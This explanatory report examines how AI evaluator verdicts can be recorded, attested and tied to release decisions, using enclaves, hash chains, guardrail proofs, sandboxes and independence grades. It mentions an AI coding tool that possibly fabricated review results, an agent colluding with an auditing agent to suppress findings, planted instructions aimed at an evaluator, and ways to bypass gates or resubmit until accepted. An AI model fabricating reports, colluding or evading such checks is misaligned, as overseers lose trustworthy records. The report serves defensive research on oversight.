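A bundle for each answer about medicines would identify the evaluator that accepted it. A regulator would also want proof of that evaluator's 10% false-accept rate, since the company could invent the figure or measure it on a better model. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the test in an enclave. An auditor supplies the test code and dataset in encrypted form, and the developer supplies the model in the same way. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data. Neither party sees the other's files, so the auditor can keep the questions from a developer who might train on them.

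If the pharmacists' test ran this way, the regulator could confirm that an evaluator with a particular hash accepted 10% of the wrong answers in a dataset with a particular hash. The result would not show which answers those were, or whether most relied on outdated guidance. Bicakci's bundle, by contrast, documents a single judgement. The company needs both kinds of record, and the evaluator's hash connects them. Schnabl and colleagues make this connection when a user sends a prompt. An enclave confirms that the loaded model is the audited one, then signs the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the audit result together.

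The paper describes the attestation as binding the result, but in its pseudocode for the audit, the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result separately. In a system built exactly that way, someone could attach a false result to a genuine attestation.

For their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so they had to use an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip (GPU), and they compressed its weights to four bits each to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them written to provoke toxic replies).

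| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The model ran on the GPU without the compression and with a different limit on input length, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy there to these differences. The enclave made little difference to the scores.

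Schnabl and colleagues give a headline cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this matches their processor run without an enclave, which cost $2.61 compared with $0.12 for the GPU. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. If the medicines company's evaluator processed 1,000 tokens for each draft, checking 1,000 drafts at these rates would take one enclave more than six days and cost $58. The GPU would take less than an hour and a half and cost $1.20. They expect that enclaves with a suitable GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

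None of the prototype's three benchmarks used one language model to grade another, although the paper lists this as a common type of benchmark. A small classifier, DistilBERT, labeled replies as toxic or non-toxic. The prototype shows that an enclave can run a language model through a benchmark, but the overhead of running a generator and a language-model evaluator together in enclaves remains unmeasured.

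### An evaluator that takes many steps

Some evaluators take many steps before they reach a verdict. One that reviews a program may open dozens of files and search for others, and each step affects the result. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a record for such an evaluator. In its setup, the owner of private data, such as a company's source code, lets an outsider ask yes-or-no questions about the data. A model in an enclave inspects the data and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

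Before the session, the owner hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The owner also signs a ticket, *T*, that sets out the terms, including how many questions the outsider may ask. If *C* is the hash of the list, the record starts from a value that combines the two and adds one link for each step:

*H*₀ = Hash(*C*, *T*)

*H*ᵢ = Hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the evaluator's request at step *i*, for example to read a file, and *a*ᵢ is the reply. Each link contains the one before it, so changing, removing or reordering a step also changes the final value. Both sides compute the chain and sign it as they go, so neither can produce a different transcript afterwards. If the owner alters a file during the session, its hash no longer matches the list and the audit stops.

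The outsider receives the verdicts and a signed certificate for each. The full log is in a separate file that only the owner can decrypt, for instance to show it to a court. With 40 questions and four possible answers to each, the outsider can learn at most 80 bits about the data (40 × log₂ 4), too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key.

The owner can still plant an instruction to the evaluator in one of the files, and Rowstron accepts that the chain doesn't prevent this. But the owner would have to do it before the session began, and would leave a signed record of the file that contained the instruction. That may be enough to deter an owner who could face a lawsuit, but the outsider would first have to suspect something, and the owner holds the log.

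The evaluator can run on a small open model inside the enclave or, in the remote mode, on a more capable model at an outside provider. In the remote mode, the enclave's measurement covers the program that sends the requests but not the model that answers them. The record therefore proves what the program sent and received, but a reader must trust the provider about which model answered. Some of the private data also leaves the enclave. In Rowstron's prototype, the owner under examination supplies the account key for the outside model and so has some influence over which model is used.

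Rowstron tested only the remote mode, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 21 published research codebases. The test computer's processor did not support the required enclave, so Rowstron emulated both the enclave and its attestation. Auditing one codebase against its own paper took 204 to 1,046 requests and about 20 to 85 minutes. In all 21 cases where Rowstron substituted a wrong paper, the system correctly answered that the code did not implement it.

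Three further questions were only about the code, such as whether it was production quality. The answers should not have depended on which paper the system had, but 18 of the 63 changed between the two rounds. The hash chain would have verified in both rounds. If the medicines company used an evaluator that consulted several drug databases, the chain could prove which entries the evaluator read and in what order, but the evaluator might still reach a different verdict the next time.

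### Four grades of evidence

How far these records can be trusted depends on who could have altered them. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade for an auditor's independence has three parts, one of which scores evidence from 0 to 3 according to the tampering it would reveal.

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The AI system edits its own record |
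| 2 | Signed entries in a log that an outside party witnesses | The above, and the operator or provider changes an entry after logging it |
| 3 | Records from attested execution or verifiable inference | The above, and the provider fabricates an entry before logging it |

No grade covers a compromise of the enclave or of the hardware manufacturer's keys.

A busy or dishonest company could defeat grade 2 evidence by skipping the evaluator, writing "accepted" beside each draft, and promptly signing and logging the false entries. At grade 3, the entry must come from the program that runs the evaluator. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model of audits, grade 3 had no advantage over grade 2 for the four faults they first considered. When they added fabrication before logging as a fifth, no grade below 3 gave any protection in the worst case. These results depend on the model's assumptions,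 but they suggest that a relying party should pay for grade 3 only if it thinks the operator might invent verdicts.

An opinion's overall grade is the grade of the weakest record it relies on. Suppose the company has an attested verdict for a draft but only an ordinary database entry to show which patient received it. Together, these records are grade 1 evidence that the patient received an accepted answer. The law may require no more than that. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

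Song's experiment illustrates the risk of relying on grade 0. In 360 of the 900 sessions, the reviewer was the same model that had written the material. An AI coding tool ran these sessions and wrote their results to structured files, without keeping the reviewers' raw output. Song audited the files before analysing them and found that, in one run of 30 reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

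This could have happened because the tool pasted genuine reviews into a script to save them, or because it made up the findings. Without the raw output, Song could not tell which, and discarded the run. In several other runs, all 30 files had the same timestamp, although the reviews were supposedly separate. Song kept the runs that had no other sign of trouble, but calls the remaining same-model records unverified rather than clean. The other 540 records, from reviewers made by different developers, each had a model identifier, a duration and its own timestamp.

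### Correct hashes of incomplete texts

Even grade 3 evidence can mislead a reader about how much the evaluator saw. If a program cuts off the end of a draft before the evaluator reads it, the enclave will compute a correct hash of the remaining text and sign that hash. The record is then sound evidence about only the first part of the draft.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements from Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure. The company had recorded hashes of the content at 3,413 public web addresses, but had to exclude 82 addresses because its program might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases, the program had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The other eight were compressed files that it had cut off at the same limit. All the hashes were correct for the bytes the program had read.

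Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record that supports a conclusion to declare its scope in three fields: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. They keep this declaration separate from the evidence grade because an operator could tamper with a complete observation and an enclave could attest a partial one. If a record doesn't declare its scope, they would allow conclusions only about the part the observer saw.

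Suppose 50 of the medicines company's 1,000 drafts are too long for the evaluator's input, and the company's software trims them. Thirty of the 50 contain an error in the missing part, and the evaluator accepts all 30 because the part it reads is correct. It accepts 10% of the other 70 wrong drafts, or 7. The gate releases 37 wrong answers with the 900 correct ones, so 3.9% of released answers are wrong instead of 1.1%. Every record still passes every cryptographic check. If the records marked those 50 observations as incomplete, a regulator would know to ask about them, and the company could not assume that its 10% rate applied to them.

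The record should give the reason for each exclusion, because exclusions are rarely random. Schnabl and colleagues skipped any prompt that was too long for the model, so their scores apply only to the prompts that fitted. In Song's experiment, eight of the 14 failed sessions came from one of the ten conditions, in which a lightweight model reviewed the material without seeing the original request. When the failures were left out, that model's score for finding errors was 3.0 percentage points higher without the request than with it, but the difference was 0.9 points when they were counted as reviews that found nothing. A medicines company that excluded every question on which its evaluator timed out might be leaving out the hardest ones.

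### What providers sign, and proofs that need no enclave

A company that rents its evaluator depends on the provider for much of this record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as it stood in May 2026. Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered model evaluation services, but none of them cryptographically signed the results. OpenAI had scheduled its service to close on November 30, 2026. None of the four companies offered a certificate for each output that tied the output to its input, the model's weights and an enclave.

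Anthropic and Google did sign passages of their models' reasoning, and Google also signed the models' requests to use tools. When a customer sends a passage back as part of a longer exchange, the signature lets the provider confirm that its own model produced the passage and that nobody has changed it. These signatures do not let a third party verify where a verdict came from. If the medicines company rented its evaluator from one of these providers, it could enter each reply in a tamper-evident log, but the record would identify the model by name instead of by a hash.

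Ansari argues that the obstacle is a commercial decision, because cloud companies already rent out enclaves and Nvidia sells GPUs that support them, and expects that providers could offer attested inference within two or three years. The review did not cover Microsoft's Azure, but Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. A company can also avoid the problem by running an open model in its own enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues did.

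A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware manufacturer. It is a mathematical proof that a computation produced a given output, and anyone can check it without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs. The medicines company would publish a commitment to its evaluator's weights, which works much like a hash. It would then attach a proof to each verdict showing that those weights produced the verdict from the recorded input, though not that the verdict is correct.

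Researchers have produced the proof for small models, but Bicakci considers the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and Ansari estimates that the overhead is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. None of the four providers offered such proofs in May 2026, and Ansari's rating implies roughly five to ten more years of research. Bicakci also considers it impractical, by several orders of magnitude, to compute directly on encrypted text, which would hide a patient's question even from the machine that evaluates the answer. Some researchers have reduced the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs by proving only selected parts of a model's computation, but a relying party then has to decide whether it can do without proof of the rest.

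## Showing that the verdict decided what was released

A complete record can prove that the company's evaluator accepted an answer about warfarin without proving that the acceptance had any effect. If the website displays each draft as the generator writes it, and the evaluator finishes a few seconds later, the patient reads the same answer whether the evaluator accepts or rejects it. An outsider therefore also needs evidence that the gate withholds each answer until the evaluator accepts it.

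### What the gate has to guarantee

The verdict decides what the public reads only if the gate has four properties.

| Property | How it could fail at the medicines company |
|---|---|
| No path around the gate | Support staff have a tool that sends drafts directly to patients |
| Verdict before release | The website displays drafts before the evaluator has finished |
| Same hash at evaluation and at release | A formatting program shortens accepted answers |
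| Complete list of attempts | The software resubmits a rejected draft until the evaluator accepts it |

The company could put the gate in an enclave with the evaluator and give it a signing key that exists nowhere else. For each accepted draft, the gate would sign a release record containing the hash of the draft and the hash of the verdict. The record would also show that the verdict came first, because the gate can't hash a verdict that doesn't exist yet. The website would display only text that matches a signed release record. The company could remove that check if it runs the website, so a pharmacy chain would have better evidence if the chain's own page checked the records. Even then, a release record for one answer would not show how many times the evaluator rejected that answer before accepting it.

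### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a system for a developer who keeps an AI agent secret but wants to prove that a public guardrail checks its answers. Users normally have to trust the developer to run this check. A careless or dishonest developer could skip the guardrail or change its settings.

The enclave starts with a public program, the wrapper, which contains the guardrail's code and configuration. The hardware measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the developer's agent, so the measurement reveals nothing about the agent and stays the same when the developer changes the agent. In the prototype, the agent can reach a language model only through a program in the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to every input, output and request to use a tool. For each question *x* and answer *r*, the hardware signs the measurement together with Hash(*x*, *r*).

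The evidence that the guardrail ran before the answer went out comes from the wrapper's code, which anyone can read. The agent is harder to verify because the hardware never measured it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, not executable code.

They simulated three kinds of tampering. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the signed document invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and changing the answer produced the wrong hash in all 100. These tests confirm that the checks work as designed, but none involved an agent trying to escape the wrapper.

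The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary machine. For example, Llama Guard's check went from 0.42 to 0.55 seconds, and Loki's from 16 to 20 seconds. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run the agent without an enclave. The difference, about $4.36 a day, is mainly because the enclave must hold an entire operating system in memory.

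The overhead was this low because no language model ran inside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through one outside service, and the wrapper called Llama Guard through another, OpenRouter. As with Rowstron's remote mode, the proof therefore covers the code that called the evaluator but not the evaluator's weights. The wrapper can, however, check that it has reached the genuine service.

A correct proof is also weak evidence of safety if the guardrail is poor. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe texts in its test set, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also study it and look for harmful answers that it accepts. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users ask for proof of a guardrail that the research community considers best practice.

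They also built a version for the messaging service Telegram, in which users can ask the agent for an attestation. Its signed hash omits the question, so a medicines service built this way could present "Yes, you can take them together" as the answer to a question about a different pair of drugs, and the signature would still verify.

The agent in this version also has to write its answer twice, first in the attestation request and then, in the same words, to the user. In the paper's example, about investing in a new cryptocurrency, the user sees an answer that starts "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the attested text starts "No. Do not put the whole". Jin and colleagues may have edited the conversation for print. Still, a language model may not repeat its answer word for word, so it is safer for the gate to copy the text.

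### Closing the routes around the gate

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a sandbox, a closed environment in which regulators could monitor AI agents before they go on the market. The system keeps the evaluator's weights inside an enclave that spans an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. It hashes the weights of every model it runs, including the "judge" that decides whether an action complies with privacy law. For each call to a model, it signs a hash that covers the weights, the input and the output.

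Before the agent reads any outside data, a planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected actions. A monitor compares each action the agent proposes with the next one on the list. The action goes ahead only if it matches and passes the other checks, such as the judge's. A signed statement ties the action to the monitor's decision, so nobody can later claim that the agent never attempted a blocked action.

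The monitor cannot see every request that a permitted tool's own code makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. In a test with 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the unauthorised requests. Duddu and colleagues then also had the operating system restrict the requests, files and resources available to the agent, and the two measures together stopped all of the unauthorised requests. The hardware's signature covers the plan that specified these restrictions, but it does not directly prove that they were in force. Duddu and colleagues leave that to future work.

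The judge can label an action compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. By the system's definition, the judge's check blocks an action only if the label is "non-compliant". An action labelled "not applicable", meaning outside the law's scope, can therefore go ahead if it passes the other checks, although Duddu and colleagues say that such cases need manual verification. A medicines company with a similar rule would release every answer that its evaluator labelled neither compliant nor non-compliant.

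Duddu and colleagues tested the judge with agents built on three different models. It blocked every non-compliant disclosure by two of them but accepted 18.2% of those by the third. The signed statements would not show this difference. Recording and attestation added less than 1% to the running time, excluding the overhead of using enclaves, which they estimated at under 7% from other studies. The tools returned placeholder responses, so the experiment did not cover real services.

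People can also create a way around the gate. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between its authors and its users. In one threat it lists, an administrator switches off the rule that requires review, makes a change, and switches the rule back on. An auditor who checked the settings before and after would find the rule in force both times. SLSA therefore advises against inferring that a product is secure from the settings of the system that produced it, and asks for an explicit attestation about the product.

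Under SLSA's *Source* track, which covers changes to source code, a lapse in a control resets the period for which an organisation can claim it. If an engineer at the medicines company disabled the gate for ten minutes during an outage in June, the company could no longer claim that the gate had checked every answer since January. The track also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, so a relying party should ask for a list of exemptions. At the track's highest level, two trusted persons must agree to each change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI evaluator would not count as one.

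A gate can also treat a missing verdict as an acceptance. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, points out that GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A change could therefore pass the gate even if the evaluator never ran. Under the proposal, the gate would block any change whose evidence is missing or fails verification.

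### Tying an approval to one act

Even a gate that always waits for an acceptance can release content using an acceptance issued for something else. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) borrows a solution from institutions such as medicine, where a prescription for a controlled drug requires several separate checks for that patient. In this design, an AI agent can plan freely but cannot itself carry out high-risk actions. It must apply to a central service, the hub, which works as follows.

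1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The hub issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources. For a prescription, these are the patient's records, a drug-interaction service and the register of licensed prescribers. Each statement contains the request's identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. Unless the rule permits the action, the hub refuses it.
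4. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

An approval for one request cannot be used for another because the identifiers differ. But a request's identifier does not necessarily specify the content. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example of releasing software, the testing service's statement contains the identifier, the test results and the expiry time, but no hash of the software. Unless the hub stored a hash when it issued the identifier, the agent could have one version tested and release another. At the medicines company, the draft's hash in the evaluator's signed record would prevent this swap.

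Software engineers have faced this problem for longer. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the Linux Mint operating system. Its developers had signed every package, but attackers broke into the website and redirected downloads to a modified copy of the whole system. The signatures protected individual steps, and nobody checked what happened between them.

In-toto, Torres-Arias and colleagues' framework for preventing such attacks, has the project's owner sign a "layout", which lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files pass from one to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record, called a link, that lists the hashes of the step's input and output files. A MATCH rule in the layout requires a file to have the same hash when it leaves one step and enters another. The user's computer checks all of this before installing the software,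 so it detects a missing step or a file that someone altered between steps. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that their three deployments could have addressed 83% to 100% of the historical attacks they studied.

The medicines company could write a layout with three steps: draft, evaluate and release. One MATCH rule would require the evaluator's input to include the generator's exact draft, and another would require the released text to be that same draft. The layout would also need to check the verdict, because a signed link proves that the evaluation took place even if the verdict was "reject". In-toto stores a test's result as a "byproduct" of the step, and the project's owner can add an inspection that requires a particular result.

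Anyone who steals the key for the evaluation step can sign a link for an evaluation that never happened, which Torres-Arias and colleagues call a "fake-check". The layout can make this harder by requiring links from two or more parties. If the key exists only inside the evaluator's enclave, a thief also has to break the enclave.

SLSA applies a similar principle to code review. An approval covers only the final version, so if an author changes the code during the review, someone must review the change. It also covers only one context, so moving approved code to a different project normally requires another review. Likewise, an answer that the medicines company's evaluator accepted for adults would need a new verdict before the company used it on a page for children.

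Circumstances can also change between the approval and the act. A regulator might withdraw a drug an hour after the evaluator accepted an answer recommending it. Salfeld-Nebgen's expiry times limit this risk, but the facts may still change before a statement expires. Koch's *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes a final check immediately before the act. The system would confirm that the item's hash and the policy's hash are unchanged, and that nobody has revoked or already used the approval. It would do this as one indivisible operation, so that nothing could change between the check and the act.

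Koch also separates permission to act from proof that the act took place. If the connection fails while the gate is sending an answer, the company may not know whether the patient received it. The outcome should then be recorded as unknown. Koch has tested the rules on prepared scenarios but does not claim that they reduce errors in production.

### Counting every attempt

Suppose the company's software sends a rejected draft back to the evaluator, unchanged, up to a fixed number of times. This may be an innocent mistake, since engineers often make programs retry after a failure and might treat a rejection like a timeout. If *f* is the evaluator's false-accept rate, and each verdict is an independent draw, the chance that a wrong draft gets at least one acceptance in *k* submissions is

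1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the evaluator passes 40% of this generator's errors, three submissions raise a wrong answer's chance of release to 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. Out of 1,000 drafts, the gate would release about 78 wrong answers instead of 40, along with the 900 correct ones.

Verdicts may not be independent draws. An evaluator that always reaches the same verdict on the same text would still accept only 40 of the 100 wrong drafts, however often the company resubmitted the others. In an intermediate case, the evaluator might always accept 30 of the wrong drafts and have a one-in-seven chance of accepting each of the other 70 every time it reads them. It would also accept 40 on the first submission, on average, but resubmitting the rejected drafts would get fewer of them accepted than with independent draws.

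| Submissions allowed | Wrong share of released answers, independent draws | Wrong share of released answers, mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 7.0% |

With no evaluator at all, the figure would be 10%.

Each release would still pass the other checks. The evaluator really did accept that exact text, and did so before the gate released it.

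One remedy is to let a single rejection block the draft. Koch would refuse a claim if any of the evidence about it is negative, so that a favourable result cannot hide an unfavourable one. Repeated evaluation then becomes a safeguard, because if the company required the evaluator to accept each draft in three out of three readings, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the wrong drafts would pass, assuming the readings are independent. The rule works only if the rejections reach the gate.

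Several of these designs do not ensure that the verdict decides what is released. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent collects the statements and decides when to submit them. The hub logs its own decisions, so a rejection that the agent discarded would not appear in the log. This matters little for a register of licences, which returns the same answer every time, but an agent could query a language model repeatedly until it returned a favourable verdict. In-toto has a similar gap, because the user's computer checks that each step has enough valid links but not whether someone discarded others.

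Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature does not prevent deletion or show that the operator reported every session. In their format, evidence of an AI code review contains the verdict and cites the log of one session. An operator who ran three reviews of the same change would have three signed statements and could submit only the favourable one. A gate that blocks when evidence is missing would not catch this, because it would receive an acceptance and no sign that anything was missing.

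KNOX has the most complete list of attempts. Its monitor numbers every entry, including those for blocked actions, and adds it to a hash chain like Rowstron's. The hardware signs the final value of the chain, so removing a rejection would invalidate the signature. But the chain stays in memory during a run, and a crash or forced shutdown erases it. An operator who controls the machine could stop it after an unwelcome verdict and start again with an empty record.

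The medicines company could close this gap by having the gate write to a log run by someone else, once before the evaluator reads a draft and again when the gate receives the verdict. A crash would then leave a first entry without a second. Every copy of the gate must use the same log. Otherwise, the company could submit a draft to three enclaves, each with a record of only one attempt. The entries should identify the question as well as the draft, because changing a comma would give the draft a new hash, and the generator might write a new draft after a rejection.

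A regulator could then compare the number of evaluations with the number of questions. If the company could submit each answer up to three times and the verdicts were independent draws, 1,000 questions would require 1,096 evaluations on average. The 96 extra evaluations would raise the share of released answers that are wrong from 4.3% to 8.0%.

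## What it means for the evaluator to be independent

Suppose the medicines company can prove that the evaluator's verdict decided every release and that the log contains every attempt. A pharmacy chain might next ask whether the evaluator is independent of the generator. The chain mainly needs to know whether the evaluator catches this generator's mistakes as reliably as it catches mistakes from other sources. The company could answer yes because another firm runs the evaluator, another developer built it, or it never receives the conversation in which the generator wrote the draft. Even if all three are true, the evaluator may still catch this generator's mistakes less reliably.

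### Four meanings of the word

- Principal independence: the party whose output the evaluator judges neither controls the evaluator nor pays for it.
- Model independence: the generator and the evaluator are different models, usually from different developers.
- Context independence: the evaluator does not see the conversation or reasoning that produced the output.
- Error independence: the evaluator is no likelier to miss the generator's mistakes than other mistakes of equal difficulty.

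An evaluator can be error independent and still miss many errors. Based on its record with other authors' errors of the same kinds, the medicines company's evaluator should accept about 40 of this generator's 100 wrong drafts. If it accepts 40, it is a poor evaluator, but it misses this generator's errors at the same rate as other authors'. If it accepts 60, either this generator's errors are unusually hard to spot or the two models share a weakness. The gate would then release 60 wrong answers with the 900 correct ones, and 6.25% of released answers would be wrong.

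The company can establish the other kinds of independence from contracts and records before the evaluator reads any drafts. But error independence depends on how the two models behave, and it can easily fail, as four arrangements show.

Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an outside firm to run the evaluator. The firm has no reason to please the medicines company, but it rents the same model the company uses to generate content. If that model wrongly learned from an old web page that two drugs are safe together, it may repeat the mistake when generating content and accept it when evaluating. Principal independence protects the public from a checker with a motive to overlook errors, but not from one whose model can't recognise them.

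An in-house team could use another developer's model instead. That model might catch the mistake about the two drugs, but the team's managers want answers to go out and could order the team to soften the evaluator's instructions. The two models may also share errors, for example by repeating a mistake from an old web page that both were trained on. Song, who defines model independence in much the same way, notes that it doesn't guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

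A different model may also be a worse reviewer. In Song's experiment, a lightweight model from another developer had an F1 score of 24.0% at finding planted errors. The model that wrote the material scored 27.1% when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation, although Song did not test the difference for significance. Different models also raise false alarms of their own. Song used keywords to classify 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, and attributed 187 of them to the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer had flagged a feature or tool connected with the generator as nonexistent. Similarly, an evaluator with older training data might reject a correct answer about a newly licensed drug.

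The simplest arrangement is to run the generator's own model in a fresh session, where it sees the draft without the conversation that led to it, in the hope that it will no longer defend its earlier reasoning. Song reported a benefit from this in an earlier paper, but later, after excluding a run of doubtful origin, found no significant difference between F1 scores in a fresh session (28.6%) and in the original conversation (27.1%). The comparison also changed whether the reviewer saw the original request, so it does not isolate the effect of context. A fresh session does not change the model's weights, so any misinformation they contain remains.

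Principal, model and context independence together do not guarantee error independence. The pharmacy chain could insist on all three by paying an outside firm to use another developer's model and show it only the question and the draft. But both models might look up drugs through the same connector, a program that fetches entries from a database. If the connector returns last year's entry, the generator writes an outdated answer, and the evaluator checks it against the same entry and accepts it.

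### A grade for control, shared components and evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence should have degrees. In a proposal that first appeared in September 2026, they grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three measures and take the lowest grade as the grade of the whole audit. The first measure is evidence, which depends on who could have tampered with the records. The other two are who controls the auditor and which components it shares with the system it audits.

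| Grade | Control | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud service |
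| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, a separate source of data, and a disclosed and verifiable origin for each model |

Ghanem and Al-Bander intend the same scales for auditors that are themselves AI systems, so an evaluator can take the auditor's place. Assuming the best evidence in each case, the four arrangements would receive these grades:

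| Arrangement | Control | Shared components | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm appointed by a regulator, running the generator's model | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| In-house team, another developer's model and separate tools | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The company running the generator's model in a fresh session | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside firm paid by the pharmacy chain, another developer's model, same connector | 3 | 1 | 1 |

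The scale for shared components covers more than model independence, so it also counts the shared connector. Context independence has no scale, and using a fresh session of the same model does not improve the grade. The grades also don't measure error independence. They count the components that two systems share, on the theory that systems with shared components fail together.

One way to reach grade 3 is to avoid learned models for the most important checks. The medicines company could write a small program that compares each dose in a draft with a table entered by pharmacists. The program would catch a wrong dose whichever model wrote it, even though the company controls the program. But if it gets its doses through the generator's connector, faults in the connector will affect the check too. It also can't catch errors in anything outside its table, such as outdated guidance on missed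 doses. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that whoever wrote the check and whoever configured the agent may have misunderstood the rules in the same way, which no list of software components would reveal.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol allows AI systems to gather evidence at any grade, but a named person must issue the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. The medicines company could have a person sign the attestation of the pipeline as a whole, but could not have a person sign every answer.

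### The case for reporting the lowest grade

The argument for using the lowest grade assumes an adversary who wants a favourable opinion that the system does not deserve. The adversary can put pressure on the auditor, exploit a weakness that the auditor's model shares with the system, or alter the evidence. Any one of these is enough, so the adversary will choose the easiest. An auditor who is appointed by a regulator but uses the audited system's own model, with attested records, would have grades of 3, 0 and 3. The average of 2 suggests a fairly independent audit, but the lowest grade of 0 is more accurate for faults that the shared model cannot detect, because the audit is worth nothing against them.

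The argument works only if equal grades on different scales represent comparable strength, and the scales don't ensure this because each one only ranks arrangements. Suppose someone split control grade 1 in two, to distinguish a team that reports to the same manager from one that reports to the board. Every higher control grade would move up by one. An audit graded 2 for control and 3 on the other two scales would then have 3 on all three, and its overall grade would rise although the audit hadn't changed.

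Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this weakness and find an example of it in their own calculations. An audit graded 1 for control, 2 for shared components and 3 for evidence scores lowest on control. Yet they assume that a team with control grade 1 reports 60% of the faults it catches, while an auditor with components grade 2 catches only 50.9% of the faults the agent missed. By those numbers, shared components limit the audit more than control does, despite their higher grade.

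Another assumption is that there is an adversary who looks for the weakest point. Many of the medicines company's failures will be accidents, which don't necessarily happen there. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise against using the grade to estimate how many faults an audit will find on average.

### A model of what the grades are worth

To compare arrangements, Ghanem and Al-Bander built a numerical model. They declared its inputs instead of measuring them, so its results are consequences of those assumptions and not detection rates for real audits. Their example is an AI agent that matches invoices against purchase orders and delivery receipts. The model includes four faults:

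- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from raising a warning
- a duplicate invoice names a different payee
- an operator rewrites the log afterwards
- the agent and an auditing agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding

Given that the agent has missed a fault, the chance that the audit brings it to light is

chance of catching it × chance of reporting it once caught

The components grade sets the chance of catching the fault, and the control grade sets the chance of reporting it.

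| Grade | Chance of catching (shared components) | Chance of reporting (control) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 29.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 90% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 100% |

Each fault can be found only if the evidence reaches a minimum grade. The hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice leave traces in ordinary provider logs, which are grade 1 evidence. The other two faults require tamper-evident records, which are grade 2. The catching rates have two exceptions. Tamper-evident records always reveal a rewritten log, and at components grade 3 a fixed check always catches the duplicate invoice.

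The catching rates come from assumptions about what percentage of the auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's. Ghanem and Al-Bander set this at 90% for grade 0, then 70%, 46% and 5% for the next three grades. The 46% is based on measurements of a panel of nine language models acting as judges. The 5% comes from a safety standard for programmable electronics, and they chose the other two values themselves.

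| Arrangement | Control, components, evidence | Worst result among the four faults |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| External firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |
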